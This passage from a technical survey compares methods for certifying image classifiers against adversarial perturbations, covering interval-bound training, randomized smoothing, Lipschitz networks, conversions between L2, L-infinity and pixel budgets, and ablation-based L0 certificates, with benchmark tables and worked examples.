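| | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 64.43% |
| | SABR, retuned | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| | SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| | IBP, retuned | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| | CC-Dist | 55.18% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.75% | 30.67% |
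| | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 28.19% |
| | CC-Dist | 43.86% | 27.61% |
| | SortNet | 25.69% | 18.18% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.62% | 14.12% |

SortNet, from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), is the only one of these that is not a ReLU network. It generalises an earlier design in which each unit outputs the L-infinity distance between its input and a stored list of numbers. If no input value changes by more than ε, neither does that distance, and the same holds after any number of layers. Each class score therefore changes by at most ε, and the margin by at most 2ε, so a margin of m certifies every budget below m/2 without interval calculations or splitting.

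This design works best at 8/255, where it beats AD-CERT by 4.55 points. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) increased SortNet's certified accuracy further, to 41.78%, by adding training images from an image generator. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks are fundamentally limited at budgets this large. At smaller budgets, SortNet falls behind by 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 10 on TinyImageNet.

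Certified accuracy on ImageNet remains low. CC-Dist certifies one image in seven at a budget of 1/255, on images with less than a tenth of the pixels of a normal 224 × 224 input. None of these training papers reports certified accuracy for full-size photographs at 4/255, the usual budget for attacks on ImageNet.

### Running times and timeouts

Melis and colleagues save time by running the cheap tests first. They discard images that the network misclassifies or AutoAttack breaks, then try IBP, CROWN and α-CROWN in turn. Only images that are still undecided go to branch and bound, with a limit of 400 seconds for that stage and 1,000 seconds per image overall. On part of an A100 GPU, the complete runs took these times:

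| Images and budget | Training | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7.4 hours | 72.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 4.4 hours | 9.9 hours |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 24.9 hours | 42.8 hours |

Certification takes longer at the smaller CIFAR-10 budget because networks trained for it depend more on branch and bound. For an MTL-IBP network at 2/255, branch and bound raised certified accuracy from 51.35% to 63.24%. At 8/255 it added less than a percentage point, from 34.64% to 35.44%, because CROWN had already certified nearly all the images that could be certified.

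An image that reaches the time limit counts as not certified, just like an image that an attack has broken. For AD-CERT at 2/255, AutoAttack left 68.39% of images unbroken and the verifier certified 65.08%, so up to 331 of the 10,000 test images were undecided. If all 331 ran for the full 400 seconds, they took up about half of the 72.5 hours. Certified accuracy depends partly on the hardware and the time limit, so an evaluator should state both and report the undecided share separately. In the competition, according to Ladner and colleagues, a correct result earns 10 points, a timeout earns none, and an incorrect result loses 150.

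Longer time limits may not be worth the extra computation for comparing training methods. Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds and still found the same best settings for each method. The verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours. On TinyImageNet they needed a limit of 250 seconds.

Certifying only a few images is a riskier way to save computation. *CTBENCH* lists adversarially trained networks at roughly 0% certified accuracy because none of their first ten images was certified within 1,000 seconds each. But De Palma certified 17.4% of the first 500 TinyImageNet images for one such network, and at that rate, a random sample of ten would contain no certifiable images about 15% of the time. Taking the first images in the file is also unsafe. One CC-Dist network for downscaled ImageNet had 5.6% of the first 500 images certified,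 far below the method's 14.12% average on the full test set, and random sampling would almost never produce such a difference. An evaluator who cannot run the whole test set should draw several hundred images at random. If there are several levels to test, it makes sense to start with the largest budget, since a certificate at 8/255 also covers 4/255, 2/255 and 1/255.

### Problems in comparing training methods

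Every method in the table has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, such as the weight w in MTL-IBP. Papers usually report results for one setting per method. Kaulen and colleagues argue that comparing methods this way reveals little about which is better, because the result depends on which point of the trade-off each researcher chose and how hard they looked for it.

Kaulen and colleagues ran the same automated search for IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, covering learning rates, schedules, attack strength and each method's own trade-off settings. For each method they kept only the settings that no other setting beat on both clean and certified accuracy. The older methods did better than their published results. At 8/255 all four methods performed similarly, and the two oldest, IBP and CROWN-IBP, were the best choice for higher clean accuracy. The paper concludes that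 interval-based training has hardly progressed at this budget since it began. At smaller budgets the newer methods lead, with SABR stronger on clean accuracy and MTL-IBP stronger on certified accuracy.

They also criticise the common practice of choosing settings on the same test images used for the reported score. When they chose settings on separate images, the CIFAR-10 results at 2/255 were worse for every method. They still followed the practice for their own main results, to stay comparable with earlier work, so the retuned figures in the table are somewhat too high, and the others probably are too.

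AD-CERT appeared too late for this comparison, but its results illustrate the problem. At 2/255, its certified accuracy is 0.54 points higher than that of the retuned MTL-IBP, and its clean accuracy is 0.66 points lower. Kaulen and colleagues disregard differences of up to 0.5 points, because retraining with a new random seed can shift the result by about that much. Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT leads CC-Dist by 5.4 points under identical conditions, 65.20% to 59.80%. But De Palma's own CC-Dist networks average 64.43%, so most of that lead reflects a weaker run of CC-Dist. Melis and colleagues concede that more tuning might narrow the gap.

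### Proof and attack on the same networks

For networks trained for certification, attacks and certificates now give nearly the same results. The first three networks below share a small seven-layer design. The last is the attack leaderboard's best network, by Bartoldson and colleagues. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
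|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP (*CTBENCH*) | 48.25% | 32.77% | 32.59% |
| AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Adversarial training (De Palma) | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% of first 500 images |
| Best attacked network | 93.68% | 73.71% | none reported |

The CROWN-IBP network's true robust accuracy lies within a range of 0.18 percentage points, or 18 test images. But the network misclassifies more than half of unaltered images, so it is too inaccurate for most purposes.

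The table also suggests that certified training accounts for less than six points of the gap between 35.84% and 73.71%, since an adversarially trained network of the same small design keeps 41.62% accuracy under attack. The rest comes mainly from the leading network's much larger size and its hundreds of millions of synthetic training images. Certified training is hard to scale to that size because interval errors grow with depth and branch and bound slows down as unstable units multiply. Certified training loses more in clean accuracy, where AD-CERT trails the small adversarially trained network by 24 points.

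If an evaluator receives a network that had only adversarial training, a verifier will probably certify almost nothing at 8/255, and the computing time is better spent on stronger attacks. Certification is still worth trying at 1/255. De Palma's adversarially trained TinyImageNet network kept 34.17% accuracy under attack, and the verifier certified 17.4% of the 500 images tested.

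## Certifying L2 levels and converting them to other norms

Verifiers for L-infinity budgets carry bounds through every layer, so they scale poorly to large networks. The most widely used L2 certificate uses only counts of the classes a network assigns to many noisy copies of an image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derived the largest radius that these counts can certify and certified classifiers for full-size ImageNet photographs.

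### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing starts from any classifier f, the base classifier, and builds a new one, g. To classify an image x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every channel value, does this many times, and returns the class that f predicts most often. Suppose class A wins a share p of these votes, and p is more than half. Then g also returns A for every image whose L2 distance from x is less than

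R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33, because 99% of the distribution lies below 2.33.

The proof looks for the worst base classifier that is consistent with the votes. The noisy copies of x form a round cloud centred on x, and a change δ moves the centre to x + δ. The worst f gives label A to a share p of the original cloud but to as little of the moved cloud as possible. To achieve this, it should use label A where the original cloud is dense compared with the moved one. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, that ratio depends only on the position along δ. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with A on the near side, at a distance σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving the centre towards the boundary by ‖δ‖₂ leaves A with a share of

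Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ ).

This share is more than half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p), which is the stated radius. The same argument shows that these votes can't certify a larger radius, because for any longer δ, the flat-boundary classifier produces the same votes at x, but g's prediction changes at x + δ.

With more than two classes, the formula treats all votes outside the top class as votes for the runner-up. Using a separate upper limit q on the runner-up's share gives the radius (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which is at least as large.

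Since the proof uses only the votes, f can have any size or design, and the evaluator does not need its weights. But the certificate applies only to g, so a developer who certifies g and then deploys f, to avoid classifying each image many times, has no guarantee.

### The sampling procedure

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it as follows:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common class as A.
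2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for A. Reusing the votes from the first step would bias the count upwards.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p from the count. The bound is too high with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return A and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

With σ = 0.25, if A wins about 99,100 of the 100,000 votes, the lower bound is 0.99 and the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. If A wins every vote, the bound is 0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.99993 and the radius is 0.95. This is the largest radius possible with 100,000 samples at this σ, even for an image that no change could push into another class. Ten times as many samples would raise it only to 1.09.

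The ceiling is also a quick check on published results, since 100,000 samples at α = 0.001 cannot certify a radius above 3.81σ. The summary table of Cohen and colleagues lists a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.5, but the ceiling for that σ is 1.91, so the result must come from a larger σ.

The error rate applies to each image, so if 10,000 images all receive certificates, up to ten certificates may be wrong on average. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which presents a rival method, argues that even this rate rules out smoothing where a guarantee must be absolute. But reducing the error rate α to one in a million lowers the ceiling only from 0.95 to 0.91. A wrong prediction can also receive a certificate, as *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) stresses.

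Computing time is a more serious problem. Certification took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image, on a graphics card released in 2018. At that speed the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take over 1,500 hours, so most papers certify 1,000 images or fewer. With 500 images, a certified accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of more than four percentage points.

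Stopping the sampling early saves much of this time. A confidence sequence is a bound that stays valid however many samples the evaluator draws, so sampling can end once the answer is clear. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison in which early stopping cut the time per CIFAR-10 image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds, while certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 fell only from 41.4% to 40.9%.

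Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes far fewer samples. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues classified an ImageNet photograph in 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can raise the abstention rate while staying within the certified radius by choosing a change that brings the vote close to a tie. The certificate guarantees that the winning class stays the same within the radius, but a small sample may still fail to identify that class, so anyone grading a deployed system should state how they count abstentions.

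### Noise and pretrained classifiers

More noise allows larger radii but obscures more of the image. With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues reached 67% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 3.0 was 12%.

The base classifier must also be accurate on noisy images. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy images had a certified accuracy of 41.4% at a radius of 0.5, while the same design trained only on clean images had 0.8%. The theorem holds for both networks, but the second one's votes are too scattered to certify more than a few images at that radius.

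Retraining on noise is a poor option for large pretrained classifiers. Denoised smoothing instead puts a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of the classifier. Together they form a new base classifier f, so the theorem applies unchanged, regardless of the denoiser's quality. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that the original version still required training the denoiser. Using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, removes that step because the model has already learned to remove noise of many strengths.

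*Beyond Classification* (2025) describes the procedure. At step t of its schedule, a diffusion model expects an image scaled by √αₜ with noise of variance 1 − αₜ. Scaling x plus noise by √αₜ gives exactly this if

σ² = (1 − αₜ) / αₜ,

so the evaluator picks the step at which αₜ = 1/(1 + σ²), removes the noise and classifies the result. (This αₜ has nothing to do with the error rate α.) The scale of the pixel values matters here. Most diffusion models use values from −1 to 1, where a σ of 0.25 on the unit scale becomes 0.5, and the right step has αₜ = 0.8.

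A single denoising pass is the usual choice, although image generators normally take many. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) explains that extra steps add their own randomness, which makes the votes less consistent. Taking a majority over five denoised versions of each noisy copy raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on unaltered images. The experiments used an ImageNet classifier with 88.6% accuracy, far higher than interval-based training has achieved. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues introduced the single-pass method in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) and certified 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 without retraining either model. However, the method requires a pass through a large diffusion model for every noisy copy.

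### Lipschitz networks

A network with a known Lipschitz constant gives a certificate from a single pass, with no sampling and no error rate. The constant L limits how far the list of class scores can move when the image changes:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂.

If the scores move by a total length s, the gap between two of them can shrink by at most √2 · s, which happens when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. The prediction therefore cannot change within

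R = margin / (√2 · L).

With L = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the certified radius is 0.35. SortNet applies the same idea to L-infinity.

Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L for the whole network. A linear layer's constant is its largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any input, and a ReLU's constant is 1. In an ordinary network, the product is usually so large that the certified radius is close to zero. A large margin alone does not make a prediction robust. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) plots an ordinary CIFAR-10 network whose margin of 10.2 on one image disappears within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 has a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

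Designers therefore build networks in which every layer has a constant of at most 1. The simplest way is to add a training penalty that pushes each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, which rotates or reflects its input without stretching it. The resulting matrices are only approximately orthogonal, so L may still exceed 1. A stricter way is to compute the weights from unrestricted parameters with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, such as exp(θ − θᵀ), the matrix exponential of a parameter matrix minus its transpose. This formula has to be evaluated at every training step.

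LipNeXt instead starts with orthogonal matrices and changes them only by small rotations, which take little computation to approximate. Approximation errors accumulate, so the training program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each epoch. LipNeXt also avoids convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution of a single channel (with wrap-around edges) preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly reversing its sign. Their network therefore mixes neighbouring values by shifting some channels by one pixel. It cannot use standard attention layers, the core of today's transformers, because they have no finite Lipschitz constant.

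Training must also enlarge the margins, or the certificates will be valid but cover only tiny radii. One common loss penalises any margin below √2 · L · ε, where ε is the target radius. GloRo instead adds an extra class that scores highest whenever the margin is too small to certify ε, and trains the network to avoid predicting that class.

Smoothing is also a Lipschitz method, because for any f, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance. This bound gives another way to derive the smoothing radius.

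### Checking certificates before using them

Several papers from 2026 report certified accuracies that an evaluator should not use without further proof. Lin and colleagues propose a faster form of smoothing that replaces the noisy copies with one pass through the network. They treat the network as linear near the image, derive an approximate distribution of its outputs under noise, and draw their 100,000 samples from that distribution, so the confidence bound covers the sampling error but not the error in the approximation. On CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, they report 81.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, where real sampling gives 0.8%. Since 100,000 real votes determine p to within half a percentage point, the new method plainly overestimates p.

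*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proves that each block of its network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 and wrongly concludes that the stacked network does too. Lipschitz constants multiply when blocks are stacked, so the argument guarantees only a constant of 1,024 for ten such blocks, and a radius computed with 2 could be 512 times too large. The baseline figures are also suspect. The paper lists 0% for ordinary smoothing on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25, where Cohen and colleagues certified 49%.

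*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier with a closed-form certificate, but the certified radius applies to the output of a pretrained encoder. Converting it to a radius for images requires dividing by a proven upper bound, rather than an estimate, on how much the encoder amplifies changes near each image.

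*RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the votes and corrects its radii on a set of calibration images. Such a correction generally controls the error rate over images like those in the calibration set, but an attacker can supply different ones. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) certifies that a detector will reject adversarial examples, so its percentages are not comparable with certified accuracy, which requires a correct and unchanged prediction.

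A certificate based on a sound theorem can still be wrong if the code has errors. Brau and colleagues cite work that found exploitable errors in the published implementation of GloRo. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance. Problems often come from the power method, which programs use to estimate a layer's largest singular value. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Gram iteration, an alternative, approaches the true value from above.

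LipNeXt's certificate is valid in exact arithmetic, but the network trains in bfloat16, a number format with two to three significant digits. If each of 96 successive matrices stretched its input by 0.1%, the true Lipschitz constant could be 1.10 and the radii about 10% too large. An evaluator can compute the largest singular value of each final weight matrix in high precision and divide the margins by the product of these values. This would leave only the rounding errors made during classification.

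### Current certified accuracy

The table gives smoothing results from Lin and colleagues for networks trained on noisy images, all with σ = 0.5. The ensemble averages several networks to form the base classifier.

| Images | Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary smoothing | 63.4% | 51.8% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| | Ensemble | 68.8% | 60.1% | 48.4% | 29.5% |
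| ImageNet | Ordinary smoothing | 56.5% | 52.7% | 45.4% | 34.6% |
| | Ensemble | 61.2% | 56.5% | 50.1% | 39.6% |

Papers on Lipschitz networks use radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, which are 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. Hu and colleagues report these CIFAR-10 results:

| Network | Synthetic training images | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
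| BRONet, 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| AOL, 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |

On CIFAR-10, Lipschitz networks do better at small radii, even without synthetic images: LipNeXt certifies 73.2% at 0.14, while the ensemble certifies 64.7% at the slightly smaller radius of 0.12. At larger radii, Lipschitz networks need synthetic images to lead. Without them, LipNeXt certifies 43.3% at 0.42, while the ensemble certifies 48.4% at the larger radius of 0.5. The comparison slightly understates smoothing's performance at small radii, where a σ below 0.5 usually does better.

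Smoothing is clearly ahead of Lipschitz networks on ImageNet. LipNeXt's largest version, with two billion parameters, certifies 41.2% of images at a radius of 0.14, while ordinary smoothing certifies 55.4% at 0.12. A second LipNeXt network, trained for larger radii, certifies 22.4% at 1.0, compared with 34.6% for smoothing. The gap may narrow as Lipschitz networks grow. On 400 ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times wider raised its certified accuracy at 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off, though extra depth stopped helping at about 64 layers.

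### From L2 to L-infinity

An L2 certificate of radius R covers an L-infinity budget ε if the largest L2 size possible within that budget is below R. Shifting all d channel values by ε has an L2 size of ε√d, so the certificate covers every budget below

ε = R / √d.

For CIFAR-10, √d is √3,072 = 55.4, and the radius of 0.58 from the worked example guarantees an L-infinity budget of 0.0105, or 2.7/255. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph, √d is √150,528 = 388, and the same radius guarantees 0.4/255. That is less than one step in an 8-bit file, so the radius doesn't certify any non-zero L-infinity level, but it still covers one-step changes to any 21,000 of the 150,528 values.

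The table converts several radii. The last column gives the number of colour pixels that an attacker may change freely.

| L2 radius | L-infinity budget, CIFAR-10 | L-infinity budget, ImageNet | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2/255 | 0.2/255 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 2.7/255 | 0.4/255 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 4.4/255 | 0.6/255 | 0 |
| 1.74 | 8.0/255 | 1.1/255 | 1 |
| 3.00 | 13.8/255 | 2.0/255 | 2 |

Conversion works better at small budgets on small images than its reputation suggests. The largest LipNeXt network has 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certifies 55.8% of images at an L2 radius of 0.42, which covers an L-infinity budget of 1.95/255. AD-CERT, trained specifically for an L-infinity budget of 2/255, certifies 65.08% but has only 79.21% clean accuracy. A developer who cares most about accuracy on unaltered images might reasonably prefer the converted certificate.

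The method fails at the standard L-infinity budgets. A budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires an L2 radius of 1.74, which σ = 0.25 cannot reach even if every noisy sample gets the same label. A budget of 4/255 on ImageNet requires a radius of 6.09, which 100,000 samples can certify only if σ is at least 1.6, more than the full range of pixel values from black to white.

Converting an L-infinity certificate to L2 is even worse. A certificate at 8/255 guarantees an L2 radius of only 0.031, because a larger L2 perturbation could change a single channel value by more than 8/255.

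### Why high dimension limits smoothing

Converting a Gaussian smoothing certificate from L2 radius R to L-infinity radius R/√d gives the best L-infinity guarantee that the votes can support, so a better proof cannot remove the factor √d. By the tightness theorem of Cohen and colleagues, the changes under which the votes guarantee the same prediction form exactly an L2 ball of radius R. Shifting every value by slightly more than R/√d gives a change outside this ball, so smoothing some other base classifier with the same votes would give a different prediction.

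*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes by changing the noise. For L-infinity, however, Blum, Dick and colleagues proved in 2020 that any noise distribution that certifies a budget ε for every possible base classifier must have a variance of at least order dε² in almost every channel value. The standard deviation must therefore grow like ε√d, as it does for Gaussian noise.

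The reason is that averaging can reveal a shift that noise hides in each individual value. Suppose an attacker raises every value of a 224 × 224 photograph by 4/255, and the noise has σ = 0.25. In the average of all 150,528 values, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.0006, and the shift is 24 times as large. A base classifier that used this average could vote for A almost unanimously before the shift and for B after it. Votes on the original image cannot rule out that f is such a classifier. Hiding the shift from every possible f would require enough noise to mask it even in the average, and that much noise would also hide the picture.

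These theorems cover certificates that use only the votes. Certificates that also use the network's structure can do better, as the interval-trained networks certified at 8/255 show. A larger d is also less harmful if it comes only from higher resolution. Cohen and colleagues point out that a higher-resolution version of an image tolerates more noise, because neighbouring pixels share much of their information. If an image has four times as many pixels along each side, averaging blocks of 16 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter. A classifier could then tolerate four times the σ, so R would grow by the same factor as √d and the L-infinity guarantee would stay the same instead of shrinking. The guarantee would still be small, and it would require a base classifier that works at the higher noise level.

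### From L2 to pixels

An arbitrary change to k colour pixels can have an L2 size as large as √(3k), so covering any change to one pixel takes a radius of about 1.73. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.95. Reaching 1.73 at that noise level would take more than three trillion copies, all classified the same way. A radius of 0.95 is enough only for images in which every pixel is almost exactly mid-grey, because no value in them can move much more than 0.5.

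With more noise, the certified L2 radius can be large enough to cover changes to a few pixels. The ceiling of 1.91 at σ = 0.5 covers one pixel, and the ceiling of 3.81 at σ = 1 covers four. Few images reach these ceilings. The 12% of ImageNet images that Cohen and colleagues certified at a radius of 3.0 are safe against any change to two of their 50,176 pixels. The L2 radius suits this threat poorly because it must also cover changes spread over the whole image, which an attacker limited to a few pixels cannot make. Certificates designed for pixel budgets therefore hide pixels instead of adding noise to them.

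## Certifying L0 levels

A small random part of an image probably contains none of the pixels that an attacker has changed. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) turns this into a certificate. Like Gaussian smoothing, randomized ablation classifies thousands of random copies of the image at test time and returns the most common label, but each copy keeps a few randomly chosen pixels unchanged and leaves the rest blank. The base classifier is trained on such copies.

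Levine and Feizi store each channel value s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a blank as (0, 0), so that a blank differs from every real colour, including black. Filling the blanks with the average colour of the training images instead lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by only half a point.

### The ablation bound

Let the image have n pixels, of which each copy shows v, and let the attacker change k pixels. A copy that shows none of the changed pixels is identical to the copy made from the original image, so it gets the same label. Only copies that show at least one changed pixel can vote differently, and their share is

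Δ = 1 − C(n − k, v) / C(n, v),

where C(n, v) is the number of ways to choose v pixels from n. The fraction is the chance that all v visible pixels come from the n − k unchanged ones. The attack can raise or lower any class's share of the vote by at most Δ. If class A starts with a share p and p − Δ is more than one half, A still wins, whatever colours the attacker used.

Take a CIFAR-10 image with 1,024 pixels, of which 75 are visible and 5 changed. The chance that no changed pixel is visible is

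(949 × 948 × 947 × 946 × 945) / (1,024 × 1,023 × 1,022 × 1,021 × 1,020) ≈ 0.683.

So Δ is about 0.317, and A needs about 82% of the votes.

Since p cannot exceed 1, Δ must stay below one half, which limits k to slightly less than 0.69 n/v. With 75 visible pixels on CIFAR-10, the limit is nine changed pixels. Unlike the limit in Gaussian smoothing, this one does not rise with more samples. Raising it requires showing the base classifier fewer pixels, which makes the classifier less accurate.

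Levine and Feizi summarise their results with the median certified radius, the largest budget at which certified accuracy is at least 50%. They measure the budget in pixels, so a changed pixel counts once whether one, two or all three of its channels change.

| Images | Visible pixels | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.72% | 8 pixels | 11 |
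| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.25% | 7 pixels | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 of 1,024 | 85.22% | 4 pixels | 4 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.00% | 16 pixels | 34 |

The ImageNet median is low mainly because the classifier gets 39% of the images wrong before any attack. Among the images with a certificate for the correct class, the median is 33 pixels, one below the ceiling. These results use 10,000 copies per image and allow a 5% chance of error per certificate, which is high. Levine and Feizi repeated the MNIST and ImageNet tests with 100,000 copies and a 0.1% chance of error, and the medians did not change.

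On CIFAR-10, the base classifier limits the size of the certificates. With 75 visible pixels, it correctly labelled 99.33% of ablated training images but only 74.08% of ablated test images. The same theorem would give larger certificates for a network that generalised better.

### Random values instead of blanks

Lee, Yuan and colleagues developed an alternative method at about the same time in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). They keep each value with a fixed probability and otherwise replace it with a different value chosen at random. Their proof follows the one for Gaussian noise, except that they sort a finite set of possible noisy images by how much more likely the original image is to produce each one than the altered image is.

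The resulting certificate is tight, meaning that no larger radius can be proved from the votes alone. It can still greatly understate the robustness of a particular classifier. Lee and colleagues checked this on MNIST images reduced to pure black and white, where each pixel has only one other value, so they could try every change to one or two pixels.

| Pixels changed | Certified accuracy | True robust accuracy by exhaustive search |
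|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 77.4% | 92.6% |

Lee and colleagues' method has a median certified radius of four pixels on MNIST, compared with eight for ablation. On ImageNet its median radius is one, but this counts channel values rather than pixels, so the certificate covers a change to one channel of one pixel. Ablation's median radius on ImageNet is 16 pixels, each of which may change in all three channels.

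Random values are less effective than blanks because the base classifier cannot distinguish them from the original values. Levine and Feizi estimate the difference for an ImageNet-sized input, assuming for simplicity that all images are equally likely. When both methods need the same share of votes to certify a change to one channel value, a copy with blanks carries about 116,000 bits of information about the original, compared with about 51,000 for a copy with random values.

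### Tighter vote counts

The 82% in the example assumes that every vote not cast for A goes to the same rival. Estimating the runner-up's share q separately gives a weaker condition, p − q > 2Δ. If the runner-up has 5% of the votes, A needs only 68%.

*Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses this condition with confidence bounds that hold for all classes at once. It also rounds the bounds, since each vote share must be a whole-number multiple of 1/C(n, v). The rounding makes the certificate provably tight but barely improves it in practice, because C(n, v) is about 10^85 for CIFAR-10 images with 50 visible pixels. The measured improvement comes from estimating the runner-up's vote share separately.

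Jia and colleagues compared six methods on 500 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For ablation, they kept 50 pixels visible on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. The table shows four of the methods, and all columns are in pixels. A certificate for three channel values counts as one pixel, and so does an L2 radius of √3.

| Images | Method | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian smoothing, converted | 11.8% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
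| | Lee and colleagues, converted | 18.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| | Ablation, Levine and Feizi | 70.4% | 67.0% | 61.0% |
| | Ablation, Jia and colleagues | 74.6% | 69.0% | 63.6% |
| ImageNet | Gaussian smoothing, converted | 22.6% | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| | Lee and colleagues, converted | 33.8% | 10.4% | 7.0% |
| | Ablation, Levine and Feizi | 60.2% | 59.6% | 58.6% |
| | Ablation, Jia and colleagues | 63.4% | 61.8% | 60.8% |

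The paper's main theorem certifies that the correct label stays among the top few labels a system returns, with a certified radius at most one pixel below the best possible. If the correct label only has to be among the top three, certified accuracy at five pixels rises to 78.0% on CIFAR-10 and 69.2% on ImageNet. This criterion is easier to meet than the one for ordinary certified accuracy, so the two sets of figures do not belong in the same column.

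### Fixed groups of pixels

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) replace random ablation with fixed groups of pixels that do not overlap, formed for instance by taking every fourteenth pixel. The base classifier makes one prediction from each group alone, and each prediction counts as one vote. Each changed pixel lies in one group and can alter only that group's vote, so k changes can reduce the winning class's lead by at most 2k. If the lead is larger than 2k, the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same. The certificate has no error rate because it does not rely on sampling.

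The bound is slightly weaker than under random ablation, but this is worth accepting for a grade that has to be free of sampling error. On CIFAR-10, 14 groups contain about 73 pixels each, close to the 75 in the example. An attacker who can change five pixels can choose one from each of five groups and alter 5 of the 14 votes, or 36%. Under random ablation the share was 32%, because some copies show two or more changed pixels but still have only one vote each. Levine and Feizi found a similar trade-off in 2022 when they removed the randomness from their own method. Certified robustness fell somewhat, but certification was much faster.

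### Box-NN

In *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) present Box-NN, a classifier that uses no votes or neural networks. It stores labelled boxes, each of which gives a permitted range for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their ranges, and the image gets the label of the nearest box.

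Changing one pixel alters any of these distances by at most one. Suppose the nearest box is 20 pixels away and the nearest box with a different label is 47 pixels away. After 13 changes, the first distance is at most 33 and the second is at least 34, so the label stays the same. In general, Box-NN certifies every budget below half the difference between the two distances.

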